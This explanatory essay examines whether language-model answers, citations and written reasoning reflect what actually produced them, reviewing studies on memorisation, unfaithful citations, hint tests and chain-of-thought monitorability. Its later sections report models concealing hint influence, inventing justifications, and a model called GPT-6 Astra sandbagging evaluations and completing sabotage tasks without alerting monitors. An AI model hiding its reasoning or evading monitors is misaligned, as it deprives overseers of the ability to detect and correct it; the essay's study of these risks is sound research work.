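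Adding the passage lowered accuracy across 38 models by 12.3 percentage points, from an average of 58.7%. All but one of the models did worse, and models that reason at length before answering lost as much as those that don't. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the drop caused by the passage. The models also tended to rate the problems as easier when the passage was added.

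Because the problems were private, the models could not have been losing access to memorised answers. A 12-point fall on an altered public benchmark could therefore come entirely from distraction. To attribute such a fall to recall, a tester needs a result that distraction alone would not produce.

Some evidence comes from changing a question in a way that keeps the remembered answer correct. In the problem about perfect powers, changing the exponent from 24 to 30 leaves the answer the same, because both numbers have eight divisors.

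| Exponent | Correct answer | Answer recalled from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 7 | 7 |
| 30 | 7 | 7 |
| 36 | 8 | 7 |

A model that relies on recall should do well with 30 and badly with 36, while one that is distracted by any unfamiliar number should do worse on both. The wrong answers also help tell the two apart, since a model that recalls the original question will keep giving the original answer, 7, while a distracted one will make various mistakes. A tester needs many such items, because a model that overlooks one divisor of 36 will also say 7.

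An altered input can also be too implausible to believe. Khanbayov and colleagues cite QuantiPhy, a benchmark in which testers multiply a physical measurement in the prompt by a factor between 0.001 and 700. A grounded answer should change by the same factor. Most of the 21 models lost about 80% of their score on this test, and even the best lost 70%. But the benchmark's designers also observed models rejecting the implausible numbers. If a prompt gives a car's length as three kilometres, a model that answers as though it were four metres may have read the figure and rejected it.

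Such a model fails a test of whether it follows the input, but it may have rejected the figure rather than overlooked it, and for some uses rejecting it is the better response. To test whether the model can use a measurement, a tester should choose a value that is plausible in context.

That limits how large a change should be, and the scoring margin sets a minimum. With a margin of 10%, Khanbayov and colleagues' calculation of the ceiling requires any two labels to differ by more than 20% of the larger one. A ruler with marks 2 millimetres apart, instead of 1.5875, would just meet that requirement and wouldn't seem odd to anyone.

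## Whether a cited document produced the answer

Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the document supports the claim. A correct citation is also *faithful* if the retrieved document influenced the claim. When a model recalls an answer and then cites a document that agrees, as in the Berlin example, they call it *post-rationalization*.

*Citation Failure* (2025) draws the same distinction between *corroborative* attribution, which finds a source that agrees with the output, and *contributive* attribution, which estimates how much each source affected it. Tests of commercial research tools mostly measure the corroborative kind. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) scored citations in reports by 14 models for working links, relevance and factual accuracy, and accuracy scored lowest. In an earlier benchmark described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial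 LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. Neither set of results measures how often a claim came from the page cited for it.

### Moving a citation with a few words

If a citation reflects where a claim came from, adding a few irrelevant words to another document shouldn't move the citation to that document. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages at a time. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked the question again.

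When the altered passage was a random one, the model cited it for that phrase in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for passages the model had rated relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. The researchers could find the original phrase in only 63% to 70% of the new answers.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman TV episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

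Citations moved in this way for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set that used web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia result as roughly one in seven, which is too high for the third set's 9.1%.

Their control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. Counting every citation of such a passage gives a rate of 79% to 90% after planting, but the rate was 100% without planting, so the high rates don't show that planting caused the citations. Counting only citations attached to the planted claim gives 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues also looked for a citation attached to the same phrase, so counting unrelated citations probably doesn't explain their 55%.

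Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points, but could have missed a smaller one. The agents also had to use the supplied passages rather than run their own searches.

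Directly rewarding the use of evidence might work better. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a search agent for reasoning that drew on the text it had retrieved, and the agent's score for this rose by about 14%. However, a judge model gave that score after reading the reasoning, so the score reflects what the agent wrote and may not reflect what produced its answer.

A moved citation suggests that the model chose its source at least partly by matching words, but it doesn't show that the model answered from memory. Qwen may have taken its answer from the article about Ledger and then cited a passage because it contained the same words. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage does contain those words, so a model that has to answer from the passages could be following its instructions by citing it. To learn where the answer came from, a tester has to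 change what the passages say about the answer.

### Replacing a value throughout the passages

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test whether a cited document produced the answer using what they call counterfactual value substitution. They find a value, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including the titles, and ask the question again. They classify the claim as coming from the passages if the new answer gives the false value, and from memory if it repeats the original. They discard answers that give neither value and skip any question that itself contains the original value.

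In one test, the date the Seljuk Empire began was changed from 1037 to 1866 in the source passages. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of the altered passages, so its answer was true but its citation was misleading. When the first iPhone's release date was changed to 1967, the same model answered June 29, 1967, which is false but grounded in the altered text.

The researchers gave six open models 800 factual questions each, with five passages per question.

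| Model | Claims from memory | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

The share generally rose with size among the Qwen models, although the differences between the three largest are uncertain. Model family mattered at least as much, since Llama's share was almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. A reader therefore couldn't identify claims from memory by looking for missing citations.

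These rates can't be compared with the 57% for Command R+, because planting a phrase tests how a model chooses its citation, while replacing a value tests how it produces its answer. Replacing a value also works only for claims that contain a suitable number. About 70% of answers to the main set of questions had one, compared with only 16.5% and 21.8% of answers to two other sets.

### Leaks, objections and disputed labels

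An early version of the experiment changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. A model that repeated 2016 from the title would wrongly count as answering from memory. Pfungst had a similar problem when the horse Hans looked around his small blinders.

Abbas and colleagues found the leak when people labelled a sample of answers without seeing the automatic labels. The leak explained 15 of the 18 disagreements between the human and automatic labels. Correcting for it by editing the titles and excluding questions that contained the value lowered the measured rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

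The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, often flagged the edits in its answers. When the edited passages gave 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, its answer repeated that year but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be wrong. In 25.7% of its records, the answer gave both the planted value and the original and disputed the source. The other models almost never did this. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the share of the model's claims that came from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%.

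After the method was corrected, three annotators labeled 120 of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers. Where a majority agreed on a label, it matched the automatic one 83% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the automatic label was "passages" and the annotators chose "memory". Most of these answers followed the passage while objecting to it. Both labels are partly right, because the model needed the passage to produce 2029 and its own knowledge to doubt it. The method has no category for answers that use both the passage and the model's own knowledge.

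### Why checking for support doesn't help

Replacing values takes an extra run of the model for every claim, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a method that uses less computation to identify claims the model made from memory. They began with the standard citation test, in which a second model checks whether a passage *entails* a claim, meaning that the claim follows from the passage.

They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If a method scores each claim by how likely it is to come from memory, its AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen claim from memory scores higher than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

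The entailment check scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the answer passes the check, as both Berlin systems would.

That explanation works for ordinary use but doesn't fully account for the experiment. The researchers also ran the check on the cited passage alone, and the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was still only 0.53. The edits had already removed the original value from the passages. None of that model's 35 claims from memory gave a value found in the passage it cited, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. Checking whether the claim's value appeared in the cited passage would therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

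The entailment model must therefore have missed plain contradictions, perhaps because the claim and the passage were about the same subject. A better checker would have done well in this experiment, but it would still fail with unedited passages, where the cited text agrees with the recalled claim.

### Attribution by deletion and by contrast

Other methods look for signs of influence. *Deletion* methods remove a passage and measure how much less probable the model's claim becomes. *Contrast* methods compare the model's probabilities with all the passages present and with none. The comparison can cover a whole sentence or only the disputed value, such as the year 1037. Abbas and colleagues tested ten methods in all, and the table groups the main results.

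| What the method measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Contrast at the disputed value | 0.79 |
| Contrast over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Effect of individual passages | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage entails the claim | 0.51 |

Deleting a passage can fail to show that the model used it if the model already knows the fact or if other passages also contain it. If three passages give the date 1037, the model can still find it after one is deleted. ContextCite, a published tool that removes many different combinations of passages, scored only 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B.

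Comparing the model's probabilities with and without the passages works better at the disputed value, because it shows what the model would have written unaided. If the model already gives 1037 a high probability without the passages, adding them changes its probabilities very little, and the claim is more likely to have come from memory. Averaging over the sentence weakens this signal because only about one in a dozen tokens (units of text, usually a word or part of one) carries the date.

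The 0.79 is also higher than a detector would achieve in practice, because the researchers already knew which value to examine. When the method searched every number in each answer from Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

Whether such a detector is worth using depends on the cost of its mistakes. Let a needless warning cost 1 and a missed claim from memory cost c, and let p be the share of warnings that are right. Each warning saves c with probability p and wastes 1 otherwise, so its average benefit is:

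pc − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1

This is positive only when p is greater than 1/(1 + c). If both mistakes are equally bad, more than half the warnings must be right, but the best result on any model was 45%. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector isn't accurate enough to act on.

The conclusion is less clear if missing a claim is worse than giving a needless warning. That seems a reasonable assumption, because a needless warning only makes someone check a sound citation. If a missed claim is five times as bad, only one warning in six has to be right, and the detector could reduce the total harm from both kinds of error by up to 46% for Qwen2.5-14B. But the other models benefited much less. When a missed claim was treated as three times as bad, the detector didn't reduce the total harm at all for three of the six models, and reduced it by at most 7.4% for two others.

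### What following an edit proves

An answer that follows an edit shows that the passages can override the model's memory. It doesn't show that the original answer came only from the passages, because before the edit the model's memory may have contained the same value. Abbas and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B show how often this matters. They checked whether the model could produce each original value without any passages, and their figures give these counts:

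| | Followed the edit | Repeated the original value |
|---|---|---|
| Could produce the value without passages | 191 | 29 |
| Could not | 199 | 6 |

Of the 390 claims that count as coming from the passages, the model could have produced 191, or 49%, without them. For those claims, the edit doesn't show whether the model originally read the value, recalled it or did both. The evidence is much stronger for the 199 claims in the bottom row, because the model failed without the passages and followed them when they changed. A tester who wants to show that a document produced an answer should combine a blind baseline with an edit.

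Even that combination can miss memorized values. In six cases, the model couldn't produce the value without passages but still gave it when the passages had been edited to remove it. Unless the edit left some trace of the value, the model must have memorized it, and perhaps needed the surrounding text to recall it.

It is also ambiguous when a model repeats the original value, because the model may have read the edited date and rejected it as absurd. Abbas and colleagues tested two models with false dates at three distances from the true ones.

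| Distance from the true date | Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The original answers were the same in all three conditions, so their basis can't have changed. Yet the share counted as coming from memory more than tripled for the smaller model. Abbas and colleagues accept that they are really measuring "resistance to contradicting evidence". They think the smallest change comes closest to measuring where answers come from, because a model has little reason to reject a date that is only a few years off.

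Implausible edits make memory look more important than it was. When memory or the document alone would have been enough to produce the original answer, and the model then follows the edit, the test misses any part memory played. The range from 1.2% to 15.7% is therefore a reasonable measure of how often these models stick to a remembered value under one set of conditions, but a poor estimate of how many of their original answers drew on memory.

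A tester could try to settle the overdetermined cases by asking the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tried this with four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters in *Context or Knowledge*. After answering "Paris", the models credited the document if it named Paris as the capital of France, and their own knowledge if the document was about something else. In the main experiment, swapping the document after the model had answered never changed this report, so the report depended on internal state left over from producing the answer rather than on rereading the document.

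But whenever the models correctly credited a document for the answer "Paris", a document supporting that answer was present. The internal state may record only that the document contained the answer, and Afendulev and colleagues say their experiments can't distinguish this from the model actually using the document.

### Frontier models

The largest model in the substitution experiment has 14 billion parameters, so the trend with size is weak evidence about much larger systems. Abbas and colleagues couldn't run their detectors on closed commercial models, which don't provide the necessary probabilities. A tester could apply value substitution to a commercial model, though, because it requires only control over the passages and a copy of the answer.

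*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports a related test of five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test put one sentence with a false answer before each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film. Claude followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 97.6%.

The wording of the request made a large difference. When the models first gave their own answer and then saw the false sentence, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. In a smaller experiment, all five models followed the sentence almost every time when told to rely only on the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

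Value substitution would count nearly all the answers in the basic version as coming from the document. Yet these models clearly had some of the facts in memory, since they often rejected the false sentence when the prompt invited them to. Whether a model follows an edit thus depends partly on what the prompt seems to ask for. The study used single sentences and asked for no citations, so it doesn't measure how often frontier models cite unfaithfully. But it suggests that a low rate of answers from memory in a frontier model could mean only that the model follows whatever text it is given.

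### Agents that search for themselves

An agent that searches the web can also use memory to decide what to look for. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions meant to require long searches. Without a search tool, the model MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the questions right in at least one of four attempts. When agents could search, more than half of their queries were based on information that first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in the search results.

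The researchers then removed every document that supported the right answer but left the search tool working. MiniMax's score fell to 8.0%, and the average for six models was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without any search. The researchers conclude that agents often use search to confirm what they already suspect.

That may be true, but it wouldn't make the citations unfaithful. An agent that gives its guess only after finding a page that supports it is influenced by that page, unlike the system that would have answered "Berlin" anyway. The fall in scores is consistent with this kind of caution, although the remaining documents may also have misled the agents.

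Other evidence suggests that agents rarely answer these questions correctly from memory alone. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on 366 questions where some found the key evidence and others didn't. Those that found it were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Still, an agent that partly remembers the answer may write better queries, so memory could have helped the agents that found the evidence.

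How often models can answer without the right documents also depends on the benchmark. *DeepStress* (2026) gave agents only false documents about the facts they needed, but the agents still answered many questions correctly on HotpotQA, an older benchmark, presumably from memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, models given only the question scored close to zero in almost every case. That is far below MiniMax's 44.5%, but the models were different, and MiniMax's figure allowed four attempts, which raises a score.

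A tester who can choose the questions can avoid most of this uncertainty by asking about things the model has had no chance to learn. *LiveBrowseComp* introduces a benchmark of 335 questions that depend on obscure facts published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. No model scored above 2% without searching, and scores with search were roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People needed about as much effort on both, so the new questions probably aren't much harder to research. Until newer models learn these facts in training, a right answer on this benchmark almost certainly depends on something the agent found. The agent could still have found the answer on one page and cited another.

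## Evidence from written reasoning and action records

An agent that finds an answer on one page and cites another usually leaves a record of the pages it opened and the text it wrote along the way. People who read this process evidence tend to confuse whether the written reasoning is sound, meaning that each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, with whether that reasoning produced the answer. The table uses the earlier problem about perfect powers, whose answer is 7, to show how one can be true without the other.

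| | The text produced the answer | Memory produced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound text | counts the divisors of 24 correctly | recalls 7, then writes a correct count |
| Unsound text | tries a few small exponents and guesses | recalls 7, then writes a count with a mistake |

A grader who reads the text can tell the rows apart but not the columns. For example, the Qwen2.5 models that Wu and colleagues studied wrote coherent solutions to problems they had memorised. A tester usually has to change something and see whether the answer changes in order to tell the columns apart.

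### Right answers with faulty steps

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students grade solutions to competition problems step by step. The solutions came from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with rewards for correct final answers. The graders had the official solutions, and each label went through three rounds of review by different experts.

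The models correctly answered 117 of the 146 problems that had a definite answer. The graders found sound reasoning in only 58 of those 117 answers, or 49.6%. The last column of the table shows the paper's percentages converted to counts.

| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
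| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| Online olympiad forum | 56 | 52 | 30 |

The zero is less surprising given that international olympiad problems are hard mainly because they require a proof. Spotting the answer from a few small cases is often much easier than proving it.

A solution failed if any step was wrong, whether the model had guessed the result, assumed what it was meant to prove or made an arithmetic error. These faults have different implications for grounding. A model that tries small cases and guesses may be accurately recording how it reached the answer, even though its solution would earn few marks in a competition.

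Guo and colleagues blame training that rewards only final answers. That is plausible, but they didn't compare these models with any trained differently. They also warn that 57.7% of the solutions they sampled from a popular training dataset contain flaws. But their results give 57.7% as the share of right answers from that dataset with *sound* reasoning, so they may have swapped the two. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

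### Letting models grade the steps

Human grading is slow, so larger studies use language models as judges. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, analysed 10,734 written reasoning *traces* from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions on school maths and science, and questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts. Three judge models gave each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. A trace's Reasoning Integrity Score is the average over all its steps, and Advani counts traces scoring below 0.8 as flawed.

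By this measure, the reasoning was flawed in 50% of Mistral-7B's correct answers, 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's.

The threshold allows more wrong steps in longer traces. One wrong step out of four scores 0.75, which counts as flawed, but one out of five scores exactly 0.8, which passes. A ten-step solution can contain two wrong steps and still pass. Guo and colleagues' graders would have failed all three, so the two studies' similar headline figures measure different things.

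The judges' agreement with one another was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but this doesn't show that they agreed with people. Advani also trained a small classifier to predict the labels from a numerical summary of each trace's text and features such as its length. The classifier caught 87% of the flawed traces without checking any of their steps, which suggests that the labels partly follow style or length.

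Qwen's rate was highest on HotpotQA, at 84%. Models can apparently answer many of these questions from memory, so Qwen may have remembered some answers and explained them badly. Supplying the right source text raised the reasoning scores most on this dataset, which fits that explanation. Asking the small models to criticise their own reasoning usually lowered the scores.

Advani's opening example shows that unsound steps can also be evidence of how a model produced its answer. Asked for 15% of 80, a model writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, gives the result as 12, and answers 12. Advani describes this as faulty logic that happens to reach the right answer. But 80 × 0.2 is 16, so following the steps correctly would not give 12. Either two mistakes cancelled out, or the model got 12 some other way and the written steps played no part. The second explanation seems more likely.

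Model judges can miss flaws like this. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten leading models to write a right answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, then asked each model to judge its own text. Agreement between the two steps, again adjusted for chance, was 1.00 for GPT-4o, 0.33 for Claude Opus 4.5 and −0.05 for GPT-5. A low figure may mean that the model overlooked the flaw or that it never managed to write one. The samples were small, but the results give no reason to assume that a newer model judges better.

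Checking one step at a time seems to help. When Guo and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge each step separately instead of the whole solution at once, its score rose from 76% to 83% on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

In mathematics, a tester can replace the judge with a proof checker such as Lean. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. An accepted proof establishes that the formal statement is true. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because a small translation error can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one.

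The check shows little about the model beyond the fact that it produced a valid proof at least once. The model could have recalled a published proof or submitted thousands of attempts until one passed. The reasoning it wrote beforehand in ordinary language may have little to do with the proof the checker accepted.

If a model proves something nobody had proved before, it can't have simply recalled the proof from its training data. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi mentions a claim that someone used Claude to obtain a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. Even if the claim held up, Lean's check would not show how the model found the proof. Mathematicians can usually accept that because they want the proof itself.

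### Adding a hint

Most questions have no formal proof, and the best-known test of production works on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, used it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it with twelve open-weight models, as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes it.
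3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

The third step makes this a test of how the answer was produced. The tester changed only the hint, so the hint most likely caused the switch. If the trace gives reasons for the new answer without mentioning the hint, it omits part of the real basis for that answer.

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When the researchers then rewarded models for following hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report on this research, adds that the models often invented arguments for the wrong answers.

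Young found higher rates than the original study. Across 10,276 answers that models switched after seeing a hint, a judge model found that 69.7% acknowledged the hint, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, had a rate of 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the original. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more generous judge. An acknowledgment rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

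### Mentioning a hint and admitting its influence

Young also marked the traces a second way, by searching for telltale phrases and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The two methods gave very different results for some hints.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
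| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search counted any trace that mentioned what the professor believes, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but only about half presented the professor's view as a reason for the answer. For example, a model might write that an expert prefers C, say it will work the problem out independently, and then arrive at C. The mention would help someone looking for suspicious traces, but anyone who took the trace as an explanation would be misled.

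The hint may not have caused every unacknowledged switch. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so a model whose answers vary from run to run might have switched anyway, leaving no influence to acknowledge. Repeating each question without a hint would show how often answers change on their own.

Selecting only cases where the model switched its answer also leaves out every case where the hint agreed with the answer the model was already going to give. Those answers are overdetermined and probably common in practice, because outside information is often right. Young cites an experiment on logic puzzles where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern is general, tests with wrong hints make models look more open about using hints than they usually are.

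Readers who see only the final response learn even less. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress mentions of the hint, but a short reply to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning, so the gap alone doesn't show that models single out the hint for omission.

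### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

A tester can change the reasoning instead of the question. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models by cutting their reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it and paraphrasing it.

Suppose a model begins to work out 15% of 80 by writing "80 × 0.15". The tester can stop it there and ask for an answer. If the model answers 12, it didn't need to write the rest. The tester can also change 0.15 to 0.25 and let the model continue. If the model relies on its text, it should now answer 20, while a model that already had the answer should still give 12. Paraphrasing the text tests whether its exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader would miss.

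Cutting the text resembles a blind baseline, and inserting a mistake resembles editing the Berlin document. Each test has the same weakness as its counterpart. A model that can answer early may still use its full reasoning when it has it, and a model that ignores an inserted mistake may have noticed and corrected it. According to Young, how much the answers depended on the text varied substantially between tasks, so a result on one type of question is weak evidence about another.

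Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, challenged the hint test with two tests of this kind. They took traces that the hint test had marked unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, and checked whether the text had still affected the answer.

In one test, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many experiments, and in 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with one type of hint. In the other, they trained the model to forget a single step and then asked for an answer without written reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, forgetting at least one step changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test. A trace passed if any of its steps had this effect, so longer traces had more chances to pass.

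These results show that a trace can matter without mentioning the hint, but not that it gives the real reason for the answer. Zaman and Srivastava's judge was also unreliable. It found only 31% of the traces that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. But the findings held when Zaman and Srivastava repeated both tests on traces that contained no hint-related words.

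### When the text carries the hint's influence

Zaman and Srivastava also separated two routes by which a hint could affect an answer. The hint could act directly, or it could change the reasoning text, which then changes the answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. They compared it under different combinations of question and text:

direct effect = p(hint, original text) − p(no hint, original text)

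indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted text) − p(no hint, original text)

The "hinted text" is what the model wrote when it saw the hint. Suppose, for example, that the model gives the hinted answer 5% of the time with its original text and no hint. If swapping in the hinted text raises this to 45%, the indirect effect is 40 percentage points, even though the model no longer sees the hint and the text never mentions it.

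With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. When the metadata gave the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger. When the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the right answers in earlier examples, more of the influence passed through the text.

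Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such text isn't purely an excuse written after the fact. This conclusion is reasonable but limited, because a model that reads an argument for C will tend to answer C wherever the argument came from. The indirect effect shows that the text could produce the answer, but in the original run the model also had the hint, and either alone may have been enough.

They also argue that a trace may leave out the hint only because it is a compressed summary. To test this, they sampled many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. This chance rose steadily with k, and for Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint it was close to 90% with 16 traces. They take the rise as a sign of incomplete rather than unfaithful reasoning.

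The rise doesn't support that. If each trace mentions the hint with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mention is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

The chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint rises with k whenever q, the chance that a single trace mentions it, is above zero. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its traces would reach 89% with 16 traces. Zaman and Srivastava also point out that the chance barely rose for the other hints in the small models, but it would also barely rise if q were very close to zero. A person checking one answer normally has only one trace to read.

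The hint test is easier to defend as a measure of whether a model reports a known influence than as a measure of whether its reasoning produced the answer. The first question is narrower, but it is often what an overseer wants to know. If a leaked answer key changed a model's answer, an overseer would get no warning from a trace that didn't mention the key, even if the key had influenced the answer through that trace.

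### Tasks too hard to do without writing

A language model can copy a suggested letter without writing out any reasoning. But it can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word, so on a task that needs more, such as a long calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A person can read them too. On such tasks, the text is much more likely to be part of what produced the answer.

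A tester can check whether a task requires written reasoning by making the model answer immediately, which gives a blind baseline for reasoning. If the model almost always fails without writing and usually succeeds with it, the writing was probably necessary. However, Young cites work showing that models can encode information in reasoning text in ways that people cannot interpret, so even necessary writing may not be readable.

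This argument supports aiming for *monitorability*, a more modest goal than full faithfulness. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines it as how far monitors can catch a particular AI system. A monitor needs only enough information to spot misconduct, and a trace can provide that while leaving out many other influences on the answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), watching a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs.

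Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, likewise recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might not last. They asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

Developers can lose the ability to monitor models through their written reasoning in two ways. Models may become able to do harder tasks without writing anything, or they may become better at controlling what they write. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined both. Reasoning without written steps improved in models that were better at predicting text before any further training, and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning text. The researchers accept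 that neither ability is a perfect measure of monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

The argument from difficulty has to be checked again for each model, because a newer model may be able to do a calculation without writing out the steps even if its predecessor could not.

### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI was reassured by how poorly models controlled their reasoning text, judging by the title of its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, it released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), this model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, describes the decrease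 in monitorability as "substantial".

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, describes two kinds of test that OpenAI ran on Astra. In non-adversarial tests, the researchers did nothing to change the signals the model gave to monitors. In adversarial tests, they pushed the model to evade the monitors. In these tests, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

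The adversarial results show what Astra can do when instructed to hide, but they don't measure how often it hides. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Both findings can be true, but the lower rate of violations becomes harder to verify as Astra's reasoning reveals less.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This argument from difficulty depends on how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's November study gives reasons to expect that limit to change.

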